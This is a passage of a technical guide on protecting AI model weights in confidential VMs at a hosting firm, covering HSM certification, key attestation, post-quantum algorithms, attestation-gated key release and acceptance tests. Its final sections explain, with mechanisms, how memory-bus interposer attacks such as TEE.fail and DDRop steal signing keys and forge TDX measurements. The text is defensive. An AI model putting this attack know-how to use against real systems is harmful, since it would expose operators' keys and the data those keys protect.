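FIPS 140 is the US standard for cryptographic modules. An independent laboratory tests a module, and the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which NIST runs with the Canadian government, reviews the results and issues a certificate. Each of the standard's security levels adds requirements to the one below it.

| Level | Physical protection | Operators | Typical use |
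|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts | No login needed | Software libraries |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering | Log in to a role | Equipment that somebody inspects |
| 3 | A strong case, and circuits that erase keys when someone opens it | Log in as individuals | Most HSMs |
| 4 | Sensors that detect penetration from any side, and protection against abnormal voltage and temperature | Log in as individuals with more than one factor | Places with little physical security |

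Level 3 is probably enough for an HSM in the developer's own guarded room. Level 4 is easier to justify when the HSM is in someone else's building, but few products reach it.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers one module at one firmware version in one configuration. According to 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026), nobody examines the application that calls the module, the access control around it, the key-management policy, the people with the operator cards, or the procedure that installed the first keys.

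For the developer, the biggest omissions from an HSM's certification are the release policy and the verifier. If the policy and verifier accept VMs in debug mode, even a Level 4 HSM working as certified will release the key to a VM whose memory the host can read.

Certified modules have also had flaws in the parts that the laboratories test. 808bits describes several:

- From 2012 or earlier until 2017, certified devices with Infineon chips generated RSA keys that outsiders could break using only the public key.
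- In 2019 Yubico recalled its FIPS-certified security keys. The self-tests that FIPS requires had left predictable data where random numbers belonged. The ordinary model, without the certificate, didn't have the flaw.
- In 2024 researchers extracted private keys from Infineon chips by measuring their electromagnetic emissions. The flaw affected a certified HSM, the YubiHSM 2 FIPS.

Fixing a flaw in a certified module usually requires new firmware, which the existing certificate doesn't cover. Validation has historically taken 12 to 18 months, so the developer may have to choose between certified firmware with a known flaw and fixed firmware without a certificate. If the flaw exposes keys, the fixed firmware seems like the better choice. A developer whose customers require a certificate should agree with them in advance that it can run uncertified firmware in this case.

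### The end of FIPS 140-2

On 21 September 2026, the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates moved to NIST's Historical list, a change that Ivezic (2026), in *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*, covered the same day. (NIST's own schedule gives the 22nd.)

An HSM doesn't become weaker when it moves to the Historical list, but NIST tells US federal agencies not to include Historical modules in new procurements. It lets agencies decide whether the risk of continued use is acceptable. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* adds that the CMVP still supports buying and using these modules for existing systems. An agency could therefore buy a spare for an HSM it already runs, but should choose a 140-3 module for a new system. The rule doesn't bind private developers, though their customers' contracts may include it.

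FIPS 140-3 takes its requirements from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790. NIST describes few major technical changes from FIPS 140-2 and several procedural ones. Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3* points to two additions: formal documentation of a module's source of randomness and, at the higher security levels, testing against non-invasive (side-channel) attacks, such as the 2024 attack on Infineon chips.

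### How to read a certificate entry

Marvell makes the HSMs behind Azure Key Vault and Managed HSM, Microsoft's central key services. The table covers NIST's *Certificate #4703*, which is for the Marvell LS2 family.

| Field | Entry | What the developer should check |
|---|---|---|
| Standard and status | FIPS 140-3, Active | That the status is still Active on the day of purchase |
| Sunset date | 5 June 2029 | Whether the HSM will stay in service after that date |
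| Overall level | 3 | The level in each area, since the overall level is the lowest of them |
| Caveat | Applies in approved mode, with the module set up as Section 11 of its security policy specifies | That whoever installed it followed that section |
| Exceptions | Operational environment, non-invasive security and mitigation of other attacks: not applicable | Whether an attack that worries the developer is on this list |
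| Module type | Hardware, a PCI Express card | What protects the machine around the card |
| Tested configurations | Hardware and firmware versions | That they match the versions the device reports |

The exceptions show that "FIPS 140-3 Level 3" doesn't imply non-invasive testing. The certificate doesn't show whether the LS2 leaks keys through its power use. The security policy mentioned in the caveat is public and is 149 pages long (Marvell, 2026).

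A product family can have more than one FIPS 140 entry, so its name isn't enough to find the right one. For Marvell's NITROXIII family, NIST's *Certificate #3930* covers FIPS 140-2 and is Historical because NIST changed its rules for key agreement. NIST's *Certificate #4700* covers FIPS 140-3 and is active until 29 May 2029. *Certificate #4700* warns that the available randomness affects the strength of the keys the module generates, so a 256-bit key may be easier to guess than its length suggests.

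Software can also receive a FIPS 140-3 certificate, so a vendor that advertises "FIPS 140-3 validated" key storage may mean a software library. For example, NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* lists the Go Cryptographic Module at Level 1, with physical security not applicable and no assurance about keys loaded from outside the module.

NIST also keeps two lists of modules that have no certificate yet, which are easy to mistake for lists of approved modules. The *IUT List* names modules still at the laboratory, about which the CMVP has no detailed information. The *Modules In Process List* names modules whose reports have reached the CMVP.

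### Where to put the HSM

| Placement | Who has physical access | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central cloud HSM, such as Azure Managed HSM | The cloud provider | The provider runs it, and key policy is in one place | If the provider also hosts the model, it has both the HSM and the server |
| On-premises HSM | The developer | The hosting firm can't touch it | The developer has to staff it, back it up and keep a second one ready |
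| Per-server HSM, such as Azure Integrated HSM | The host | Keys in use stay out of the server's memory, with no network delay | It sits in the building of the party that the developer doesn't trust |

Microsoft is building its Integrated HSM into every new Azure server. The company argues that a central HSM creates bottlenecks and that compromising one affects many customers at once. Both points matter for a service that signs thousands of requests a second, but the developer's broker uses the HSM only when a VM starts, so a network delay hardly matters.

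An on-premises HSM or one at a different cloud provider looks best for the weights' key, because the hosting firm then controls only one side of the exchange. The per-server HSM suits keys that never need to leave it, such as the VM's private key for customer connections. Stealing that key made the relay attacks on attested TLS possible. An intruder in the VM could presumably still use the HSM to sign, but couldn't copy the key to another machine. Microsoft says the per-server HSM supports TDISP, which would tie it to one confidential VM.

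Microsoft describes the Integrated HSM as "engineered to meet" Level 3 but cites no certificate, so a buyer should ask for the certificate number. Microsoft has published the firmware and an outside audit, which many HSM makers don't do. Its claim that customer control is "enforced by silicon, not policy" is overstated, because someone still has to decide which VM may use which key.

### Checking that the HSM holds the key

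A developer who rents an HSM can't see whether the provider created the key in hardware or in an ordinary program. Key attestation lets the developer check this. The HSM signs a statement describing the key and its attributes, using a signing key that the HSM's manufacturer has certified.

Microsoft released this feature for Azure Managed HSM in June 2025. chenkaren (2025), in *General Availability*, a post on Microsoft's security blog, gives the steps:

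1. Download Microsoft's open-source Python scripts.
2. Install the packages they need.
3. Fetch the attestation data from the HSM with a command-line tool.
4. Run the script, which checks the certificate chain and displays the key's attributes.

The developer should verify the key's attestation before encrypting any weights with the key, and confirm that the HSM generated the key itself, because an imported key may have a copy elsewhere. The developer also has to check that the attested key is the one that protects the weights, because a provider could show a valid attestation for another key. In a comment on Microsoft's post, a reader asked why one of the certificates included the words "for non-FIPS mode". A developer who sees these words should find out why they are there before relying on the HSM's FIPS certificate, which applies only in approved mode.

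Attestation describes the key inside the HSM. It can't show where the copies that the HSM has already released are now.

### Algorithms that a quantum computer could break

A large quantum computer could break RSA, Diffie–Hellman and elliptic-curve cryptography, including the ECDSA signatures in a TDX quote. AES-256 and SHA-384 would be much less vulnerable. NIST has standardised replacements for the public-key algorithms, chiefly ML-KEM for establishing keys and ML-DSA for signatures.

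| Where the chain is vulnerable | What an attacker could do | State of the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| TPM signatures (RSA or elliptic-curve) | Forge a quote | Depends on the TPM's maker, and may need a new chip |
| TDX quote signatures (ECDSA) | Make an ordinary program look like a confidential VM | Depends on Intel, which defines the quote format |
| GPU signatures and SPDM key exchange | Imitate a GPU, or decrypt recorded traffic | SPDM 1.4 supports new algorithms, but the GPU and driver must too |
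| RSA wrapping of the weights' key | Unwrap a recorded key | ML-KEM is available, but in few certified HSMs |
| TLS connections from customers | Read recorded prompts | Browsers and OpenSSL already include new key exchange |

The developer should replace the algorithms for key wrapping and key exchange first. The hosting firm already has the encrypted weights on its disks and can record the wrapped key as it crosses the network. If the firm can break RSA ten years from now, it can unwrap the key and decrypt the model. Signatures are less urgent because an attacker has to forge one while someone still relies on it, so forging a 2026 attestation quote in 2036 would be useless.

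The developer may be able to change the wrapping without waiting for Intel. REPORTDATA contains a hash of the VM's public key, so a 1,568-byte ML-KEM key can be used as easily as an elliptic-curve one. The VM, the broker and the HSM would all have to support ML-KEM.

Few certified HSMs support post-quantum algorithms. In *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, Hurst (2026) found that 23 of 854 FIPS 140-3 records in December covered ML-KEM or ML-DSA, 17 of them for software and six for HSMs. His breakdown implies that all six HSM records cover ML-DSA and at least five cover ML-KEM, which is needed for key wrapping. Validation also lags behind release. OpenSSL included both algorithms in April 2025, but its certificate came about 19 months later.

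Thales TCT, which builds its Luna T-Series for US government agencies, has a certified HSM with both algorithms. Encryption Consulting reports that several mainstream products, including Marvell's LiquidSecurity 2, were still waiting in late 2026 for a certificate that covers them. Buyers can also confuse approval of the algorithms, which shows that they give correct results, with approval of the module, which also covers how the device protects the keys. In September 2025 Entrust had NIST validation for the new algorithms in its nShield HSM but had only submitted the module itself for approval, according to Biometric Update's *Entrust hardware security module running PQC algorithms validated by NIST program*.

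### The December 2026 warning

On 2 December 2026, the NSA (2026) urged operators of US national security systems to switch faster to quantum-resistant encryption, after AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use. In a joint statement, the NSA and two other US government bodies said the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Experts told Geller (2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*) that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to move quickly.

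New purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. For other federal systems, the White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) tells agencies to remove as much of the quantum risk as feasible by the end of 2030. An HSM bought now could easily still be in use then.

The NSA singles out firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust because their algorithms may be difficult or impossible to replace after purchase. This applies to much of the developer's chain. The developer can update the broker in an afternoon but can't replace a key that the manufacturer burned into a GPU. The agency advises buyers to require the new algorithms in their contracts and to choose equipment with spare memory and processing power for later changes.

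According to Otto, research that Anthropic published that week weakened the mathematics behind both replacements, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, though not enough for a practical attack. The developer can derive the wrapping key from two secrets, one agreed by an elliptic-curve exchange and one by ML-KEM, so that an attacker has to break both.

The Luna T-Series also supports Leighton–Micali signatures for signing firmware, which depend only on hash functions. Each signature uses up a one-time key, and reusing a key can let an attacker forge signatures. An HSM can prevent reuse by keeping count of the keys used, but restoring an old backup could reset the count.

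## Releasing the model key

The developer uses two keys so that the HSM doesn't have to decrypt the weights itself. A data key encrypts the weights, and a master key that stays in the HSM encrypts (wraps) the data key. This is called envelope encryption.

The hosting firm can store the encrypted weights and the broker can store the wrapped data key in an ordinary database, because both are useless without the master key. The developer can also replace the master key without re-encrypting the weights. In a toy version, wrapping adds the two keys and takes the remainder after dividing by 101. A data key of 58 and a master key of 31 give a wrapped key of 89. With a new master key of 77, the wrapped key becomes 34, but the data key is still 58 and decrypts the same file. NVIDIA's *Control Plane Operations* describes a similar arrangement, where one master key wraps a separate key for each group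 of stored secrets.

### The release from start to finish

The steps below combine NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* with the messages in *KBS Attestation Protocol*, the specification that the open-source project Confidential Containers uses. The developer's data key is K-204, and the VM runs image 8.

1. The developer builds image 8, approves its measurements, generates K-204 at random and encrypts the weights with it. The HSM wraps K-204 with the master key.
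2. The developer registers the wrapped key and a release policy with the broker, then sends the image and the encrypted weights to the hosting firm.
3. The hosting firm boots image 8 as a confidential VM, and the VM opens an SPDM session with each GPU.
4. The VM asks the broker for K-204. The broker replies with a session identifier and the nonce 7310.
5. The VM generates a key pair in its private memory and collects the GPU reports. It gets a quote over a hash of the nonce, the public key and the reports, and sends all of this except the private key.
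6. The verifier checks the evidence and signs a result that includes the public key.
7. The broker compares the result with the release policy for K-204.
8. The HSM unwraps K-204 and wraps it again, this time to the VM's public key. Both operations happen inside the HSM, so the broker never has the unencrypted key.
9. The VM unwraps K-204, adds the release marker to RTMR3, and decrypts the weights in its private memory. The weights then go to the GPUs over the protected link.
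10. The VM erases K-204 and the private key, and the inference server starts accepting prompts.

The VM also needs to know that it has reached the right broker. An impostor couldn't learn K-204, but it could send the VM the key to a different model, and customers would get that model's answers. The protocol therefore runs over HTTPS, but it leaves the builder to put the broker's public key in the VM, and the measured image is a good place for it. *Attestation with Trustee*, the guide to Confidential Containers' verifier and broker, includes an example in which the kernel command line gives a plain HTTP address for the broker. A VM with that setting can't check the broker's identity.

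### A release policy and its conditions

| Condition | The broker releases K-204 only if | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | The developer's own verifier signed the result | Another verifier may apply looser rules |
| Freshness | The evidence contains this session's nonce, which is less than 5 minutes old | The host can't use saved evidence |
| Certificates | Every chain ends at Intel's or NVIDIA's root and contains no revoked certificate | The chips are genuine, and their makers still vouch for them |
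| Versions | The processor's firmware and the TDX module meet the developer's minimum | Older versions have known flaws |
| Debug | Debug mode is off | MRTD is the same in both modes |
| Software | MRTD and RTMR1 to RTMR3 match image 8, and every log entry in RTMR0 matches a rule | The VM booted the developer's software and doesn't already have the key |
| GPUs | Eight different GPUs report confidential mode on, CC DevTools off and approved firmware | A single bad GPU could leak its share of the weights |
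| Recipient | The HSM will wrap K-204 to the public key in the result | The host can't substitute its own key |

The broker refuses any request that fails even one condition.

Confidential Containers divides this work between two policies. The attestation policy compares the evidence with the reference values and gives each device a status, such as "affirming" or "contraindicated". The resource policy then uses those statuses to decide which keys a VM may receive, which keeps it short. Several of the project's sample policies require an affirming status from the processor but don't check the GPU's, so a developer who copies one could release the model key to a VM whose GPU hasn't passed attestation. The verifier's result gives the GPU its own status, so the resource policy needs a separate line for each device.

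NVIDIA's *IP Protection Security Architecture with FLARE and Confidential Computing* has a sample that looks stricter because it compares the processor's launch measurement with one exact value. But the sample doesn't check the overall status, so a VM with the right measurement and outdated processor firmware could pass. The paper's design releases keys in two stages. The startup program gets a disk key after the verifier checks only the processor, because the GPU isn't needed yet, and the verifier checks the GPU later. A developer who uses this design should keep K-204 for the second stage.

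A key-release policy that checks only the launch measurement is also a mistake when several customers' containers share a confidential VM. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a Kubernetes system in which that measurement covers the whole machine but not the containers that start on it later. Under such a policy, any container on the machine could fetch another container's key. In the developer's VM, RTMR3 identifies the container.

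### Five requests

| Request | Result | Condition that fails | What still looks correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 8, unchanged | Released | None | Everything |
| Image 8 with `init=/bin/sh` added to the kernel command line | Refused | Software, because RTMR2 differs | Signatures, nonce, MRTD and GPUs |
| Image 8 with one GPU outside confidential mode | Refused | GPUs | Everything about the processor |
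| Yesterday's evidence with nonce 7310, when today's nonce is 2265 | Refused | Freshness, because REPORTDATA doesn't match | Signatures and measurements |
| Image 8 on a processor whose certificate Intel has revoked | Refused | Certificates | Everything else |

The added setting in the second request makes Linux start a command shell instead of its usual startup program. According to NVIDIA, the launch measurement on AMD's SEV-SNP includes the kernel command line only if the host's virtualisation software runs with the option `kernel-hashes=on`. If the developer records the reference value with the option off, that value covers only the firmware and will match no matter what command line the host supplies.

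The approved image should stop by itself when it finds a GPU outside confidential mode, so the broker may never receive the third request. The policy still needs the GPU condition in case the check in the image doesn't work.

*KBS Attestation Protocol* specifies error 401 for a VM that hasn't completed attestation and 403 for one that has but isn't authorized to receive the key. Old nonces and invalid signatures should therefore lead to 401. A wrong measurement can lead to 403, because the verifier may still sign a result that gives the VM a bad status. Any other service that accepts these results has to check the status as well as the signature.

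### Azure Secure Key Release

In Microsoft's design, the VM sends its evidence to an attestation service, which returns a signed token. The VM passes the token to Azure Key Vault, which checks it against a policy attached to the key. If the token satisfies the policy, the vault wraps the key with a public key named in the token.

The policy language can test whether a value in the token equals a given value, and combine such tests with "all of" and "any of". It can't express a minimum firmware version except as a list of acceptable versions.

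Microsoft's sample policy requires an AMD SEV-SNP processor and a VM that complies with Azure's rules for confidential VMs. Neither condition identifies the software, so the key's safety depends on which VMs have permission to request it. An administrator who can log in to one of those VMs can probably get the key with their own program. The sample token includes the launch measurement and lists the PCRs the service examined but omits their values, so a policy based on it probably couldn't detect the changed kernel command line.

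In the sample, the key that leaves the HSM is an RSA or elliptic-curve private key. With envelope encryption, the developer would use the RSA key to wrap the data key, so the VM would receive the master key itself. The developer should therefore create a separate master key for each version of the model. The vault also requires an RSA public key for the wrapping, so the developer can't yet switch this step to ML-KEM.

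A token is valid for 8 hours, and the sample token has an empty nonce. A thief can't use a stolen token without the VM's private key. But if the developer changes the attestation service's rules at noon, a VM with a token issued at 11:00 could still get the key until 19:00. A change to the key's release policy takes effect sooner.

Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar* allows other attestation services if their tokens have the right structure and their web certificate comes from DigiCert, a commercial certificate authority. The developer could therefore run a verifier that checks both the TDX quote and the GPU reports and issues one token. Something like this seems necessary for GPUs. In a feature request to NVIDIA, *Enclave key generation + OIDC discovery for NRAS*, a user complains that the large cloud key services don't check NVIDIA's GPU tokens, so every customer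 has to build a broker to translate them.

### A broker in front of an HSM

NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a design that uses two products from the security company Fortanix. One checks the processor and GPU evidence and issues the VM a certificate, and the other stores the model key and releases it under an approved policy. In Fortanix's instructions for TDX, the key store accepts any client certificate signed by a trusted certificate authority. The key store checks this certificate instead of the evidence, so anyone who controls that authority can issue one to a machine that has never attested.

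Confidential Containers puts a broker in front of the key store, as in the ten steps above, but its HSM support differs from step 8. The broker takes unencrypted keys, so the HSM stores K-204 as an ordinary secret and returns it on request. The broker then encrypts it for the VM. Anyone with full control of the broker's machine could read K-204 from memory, even if the HSM has a Level 3 certificate. The developer can run the broker in its own confidential VM, or write a plugin that has the HSM wrap the key.

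By default, the broker keeps its keys in ordinary files and releases them to any real confidential VM, whatever software it runs. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure* also describes a "Permissive" profile for testing that allows every request. A developer who tests with either setting will see the approved VM get its key and may wrongly conclude that the policy works.

### AWS key conditions

AWS's Key Management Service (KMS) keeps the master key inside the service. The VM sends the wrapped data key with a signed attestation document. KMS checks the document against conditions in the master key's policy, unwraps the data key and encrypts it with the public key in the document. According to AWS, the reply contains only this encrypted form.

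AWS's *Condition keys for NitroTPM* gives a sample policy that releases the key only if PCR 4 has a certain value. KMS refuses a request without an attestation document and records the PCR value in the audit log. PCR 4 identifies the boot loader, so the developer would need further conditions to detect changes that only other registers record. These conditions work only with AWS's Nitro systems, so they don't help with a TDX server at another hosting firm.

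AWS warns that its default key policy gives the account that owns the key full access, including decryption. If account-wide permissions can govern the key, any administrator who manages them can write a rule that allows decryption without the attestation condition, as Anjuna's *Updating the KMS Policy to Authorize AWS Nitro Enclaves* points out. To prevent this, the developer can exclude decryption from the account's general rights, so that only the rule with the attestation condition allows it.

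There is no common standard for key release yet. *Integration of Remote Attestation with Key Negotiation and Key Distribution mechanisms* (Xia, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format that binds a VM's environment, public key and session together for use with different key services.

### Who could release a key without valid evidence

| Design | Who could do it | How to make it harder |
|---|---|---|
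| Azure | Anyone who can edit the release policy, or who controls the attestation service it names | Make the policy immutable and use the developer's own verifier |
| NVIDIA's design with Fortanix | Anyone who controls the certificate authority or the key store's policy | Keep the authority's signing key in an HSM and limit who can use it |
| Confidential Containers | Anyone with the administrator's key, or full control of the broker's machine | Keep the administrator's key in an HSM and run the broker in a confidential VM |
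| AWS | Administrators who can change the key's policy or, with default settings, the account's permissions | Remove decryption from the account's general rights and restrict policy changes |

Microsoft's sample leaves the key release policy editable. A policy marked immutable can't be changed, according to *KeyReleasePolicy interface*, part of Microsoft's programming reference. If an immutable policy names image 8, the developer needs a new key for image 9. With envelope encryption, the developer only has to wrap the data key again with the new key.

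In Confidential Containers, one administrator's key can change the policies and reference values. The standard installation generates this key automatically and stores it in a folder on the broker's machine. NVIDIA recommends installing the broker, verifier and reference-value store together, so an intruder on that machine may control all three.

With dual approval, one dishonest employee or one stolen password isn't enough to change the policy. Dual approval should cover the policy, the reference values, the verifier's signing key and any certificate authority whose certificates the key store accepts. The system has to enforce it, for example by keeping the administrator's key in an HSM that requires two people's cards, because an office rule alone won't stop someone who has the key file.

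Dual approval adds little if the second person approves whatever the first one submits, so the second approver should rebuild the image and compare the hashes. Dual approval also doesn't stop an intruder who can read keys directly from the broker's memory. One person should be enough to switch off key release in an emergency, since a mistaken shutdown reduces availability but doesn't expose the weights.

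### Acceptance tests

NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* lists what can go wrong and what the operator should see. The developer can run its cases with a harmless test key before trusting the system with K-204:

| Test | Expected result | What the log should show |
|---|---|---|
| Boot image 8 | The test key arrives, but only after attestation succeeds | The verifier's decision, then the release |
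| Boot an image with one changed file | No key | The reference value that didn't match |
| Change the firmware, kernel or number of virtual processors | No key | The measurement that changed |
| Switch one GPU out of confidential mode | The VM stops, or the verifier refuses | The GPU's mode |
| Give the verifier an expired revocation list | Attestation fails before any key release | The list's name and the error |
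| Disconnect the HSM | The VM stops with a useful error | Type of HSM error, key, request and policy version |
| Disable the key and restart the VM | The VM can't decrypt the model and doesn't serve it | The refusal, key and policy version |
| Try SSH, the console, a debugger and a memory dump | Every attempt fails without exposing the model or key | The rule that blocked it, and no model data |
| Rotate the key and request the old one | Only the new key is available | The new hashes and the approval |

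The list doesn't include replayed evidence or a substituted public key, so the developer should add both. A revoked certificate is harder to test, because Intel won't revoke a working processor's certificate on request. The developer can instead set up a copy of the verifier that trusts a test root certificate, then revoke a certificate issued under that root.

Each test should change one thing, and the broker should give the expected reason for refusing. If a changed image fails to get the key because the network is down, the developer learns nothing about the measurement check. Booting the approved image after each refusal also helps, since a broken broker that refuses every request would pass nearly every test.

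NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* names the fields that each log entry should contain. For the changed kernel command line, an entry might look like this:

```
time:         2026-12-05 14:02:11 UTC
vm:           server17-vm3
image:        8
measurement:  RTMR2
verifier:     verifier-1
policy:       12
attestation:  refused
key release:  refused
reason:       kernel command line not approved
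```

The log should leave out keys, prompts, customer data and confidential model names, so a neutral label such as K-204 is a good way to identify the key. The developer should keep its own copy of the log, because the hosting firm could edit a copy stored on the firm's servers.

When a legitimate VM is refused, someone has to find out which value changed. NVIDIA's FLARE image writes its measurement to a boot log on the host even if the boot fails. A common harmless cause of a mismatch is a timestamp or random identifier in the kernel command line, which gives every boot a different measurement.

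NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* calls for both successful and failing tests after any update to the verifier, broker or HSM.

### Outages and restarts

If the broker or HSM goes down, running VMs keep serving the model because they already have the weights, but new and restarted VMs can't get the key. A brief broker outage may go unnoticed until a power cut restarts every server at once. The developer needs a second broker and a second HSM, and should test switching to them. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* notes that its release for Confidential Containers covers neither a backup broker nor an external key service, so the developer has to design both.

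The verifier also needs NVIDIA's reference values for the GPUs, and NVIDIA advises sites without an internet connection to store them in advance. During an outage, an operator may be tempted to restore service by switching to an allow-all policy or saving K-204 on the server's disk, but either might let the hosting firm get the key without an approved VM.

Every restart repeats the procedure with a new nonce and a new key pair. *KBS Attestation Protocol* allows a VM that has attested successfully to request more keys in the same session without sending new evidence. An intruder who takes over the VM during that session could also request keys, and the release marker in RTMR3 wouldn't prevent this because the broker doesn't check the registers again. The developer should end the session as soon as the broker has sent K-204.

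Some VMs also have an encrypted disk that must remain readable after a restart. *Disk encryption using attestation for Confidential VMs* (Vara Larsen, 2026) proposes creating the disk's key at first boot, storing it with the broker, and fetching it through attestation at every later boot. When the developer replaces image 8 with image 9, the policy must release the disk key to image 9, or the data becomes unreadable.

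In an emergency, NVIDIA lets the hosting firm's staff restart or replace the VM but gives them no access to keys. If they change a measured component, the broker refuses the VM until someone reviews and approves the new measurement.

### Rotation and deletion

Replacing the master key is quick, because the HSM only has to wrap each data key again. This doesn't help if the data key K-204 has leaked. The developer then has to encrypt the weights with a new data key, send the whole file to the hosting firm again, restart the VMs and retire K-204. This protects later versions of the model, but anyone who has K-204 and kept the old encrypted file can still decrypt it.

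A deleted key may also remain recoverable for some time. In Microsoft's sample, this period is 90 days unless someone purges the key. The developer should disable release immediately and then check that the HSM's backups don't contain another copy.

Once every copy of K-204 is gone, the encrypted files on the hosting firm's disks can't be decrypted. But a VM that has already decrypted the weights doesn't need the key, and it can keep serving the model from GPU memory until someone shuts it down. The developer could build the image to attest again every hour and stop if the broker refuses. That would work for a VM that still runs the approved software, but an intruder who controls the VM could remove the check. Destroying the key also won't erase weights that the intruder has already copied.

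## Attacks that forge or bypass the measurements

The release policy for K-204 assumes that the processor keeps its signing key secret and signs the true register values. Since September 2025, researchers have broken both assumptions on current servers. Some attacks need brief physical access to the server and a cheap circuit board. Others need only control of the host's software, which the hosting firm already has.

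### Four attacks on the memory bus

The processor encrypts a confidential VM's data before sending it to the memory modules. In four attacks, researchers placed an interposer between a memory module and its slot to watch or disturb that traffic. Earlier work put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. For *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron.

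| Attack | Cost of parts | Hardware attacked | Result | What failed | Vendors' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (September 2025) | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX, DDR4 memory | Forged SGX quotes | Secrecy of memory | Intel: out of scope |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under €50 | Intel SGX, DDR4 memory | Read and write access to protected memory | Separation of memory addresses | Intel: out of scope, but an optional mode helps |
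| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Under $1,000 | 5th-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5, DDR5 memory | Forged SGX and TDX quotes | Secrecy of memory | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
| DDRop (September 2026) | $159 | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 memory | False TDX launch measurement | Freshness of memory | Intel had already excluded replay devices |

WireTap and Battering RAM preceded TEE.fail and DDRop. WireTap took less than 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company that relies on this hardware. Battering RAM made two addresses point to the same memory location. KU Leuven, the university where much of that work took place, stressed that Intel and AMD had already issued software fixes for the team's earlier attack, BadRAM. DDR5 memory uses a different command format, which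 blocks Battering RAM's address manipulation but did not stop TEE.fail or DDRop.

### Why encrypted memory can leak a signing key

TDX and SEV-SNP encrypt memory deterministically, so writing the same data to the same address under the same key always gives the same ciphertext.

In a toy version, the ciphertext is (7 × data + 13 × address) mod 101. At address 3, the value 5 becomes 74 and the value 9 becomes 1. If a VM writes 5, 9 and 5 to that address, the interposer records 74, 1 and 74. An observer without the key can tell that the first and third values are equal, and one who knows from elsewhere that the first was 5 also learns the third.

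This can be enough to steal a signing key. The signing code that Chuang and colleagues attacked builds a table of numbers in memory, then fetches entries according to successive pieces of the private key. They matched the ciphertext of each fetched number to an entry in the table, and so recovered the key piece by piece from a single signature.

Intel's older SGX for PCs resisted this kind of attack by changing an input to the cipher at every write, so the same data produced different ciphertext each time. But it could encrypt only 512 MB, and Intel dropped the protection to reach the 1 TB that servers need. *TEE Anchor* (2026) reports that Intel has discontinued the PC version, partly because of its performance. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update can't change the encryption engine, so servers already in use will stay vulnerable.

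### TEE.fail and the borrowed GPU report

Chuang and colleagues extracted the Intel-certified key of a machine that Intel listed as up to date. They could then certify their own quoting key and sign quotes with any contents on any computer, even one without TDX. According to the Ritual employee's post, one forged quote got Intel's highest status despite having nonsensical measurements. A verifier that also checks measurements against approved values would reject that quote, but a forger can enter the approved values just as easily.

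The attacker needs both the interposer and control of the host's operating system, because the interposer watches only one memory channel and the attacker has to steer the right data onto it. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, gives the duration as three minutes and the post gives it as about 15, either of which would fit into a routine maintenance visit.

The researchers also attacked dstack, a toolkit for running containers in TDX virtual machines. They presented an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own, and dstack accepted it. Two applications, one of them a chat interface for a language model, passed NVIDIA's checks while their workloads ran unprotected. The GPU's report was genuine, but there was no approved VM to link it to the processor's evidence.

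AMD's Zen 5 has an optional feature, ciphertext hiding, that stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory. It doesn't stop a device on the memory bus from reading it, and Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL inside a confidential VM on a system where the feature was available.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists 4th and 5th generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 as the affected platforms, and repeats that memory bus interposition attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigations because AMD also considers these attacks out of scope.

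### DDRop and the missing freshness

TEE.fail only observes traffic on the memory bus. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a device that makes the memory module discard chosen writes without the processor detecting it. The parts cost $159 per device when someone builds ten, excluding labour. The attacker needs one brief visit to install the device and does everything else in software.

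Memory is fresh if every read returns the latest value written. In the toy cipher, suppose address 3 holds 74, the encryption of 5. The processor writes 9, which should replace 74 with 1, but the write is lost. The next read returns 74, which is still a valid ciphertext for that address, so the processor decrypts it to 5 and detects no error. To detect the stale value, the processor would need its own record of what it last wrote, such as a counter for each location. Server designs omit this record so that they can protect large amounts of memory.

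In TDX, the attack works on the page tables, which determine the physical memory that each VM can reach. The TDX module clears a new table by writing empty entries to it. If those writes disappear, the table keeps entries that the attacker prepared earlier, and the attacker's own VM can then reach any physical address. De Meulemeester and colleagues used this in two ways:

- They switched a victim's VM into debug mode, copied its memory unencrypted, and restored the original settings. Each attempt has a 50% chance of setting the debug flag, so four attempts would succeed about 94% of the time. The victim's attestation status looked the same afterwards.
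- They started a rogue VM and overwrote its MRTD with that of a trusted workload. The TDX module then put the false value into a valid report.

A false MRTD also makes the RTMRs worthless, because rogue firmware can submit the approved hashes for the boot loader, kernel and container while running something else.

TDX's optional cryptographic integrity mode adds a check that depends on each VM's key. It stops an attacker's VM from tampering with another VM's memory, because the two use different keys. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that the researchers read a victim's memory and toggled debug mode only in the default mode, called logical integrity. The stronger mode doesn't protect the release of the key, because the rogue VM's control data uses the attacker's own key and passes the check, so the attacker can still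 forge the measurement. The developer should still ask for this mode, since it protects a VM that already holds the weights.

### Attacks on AMD processors through software

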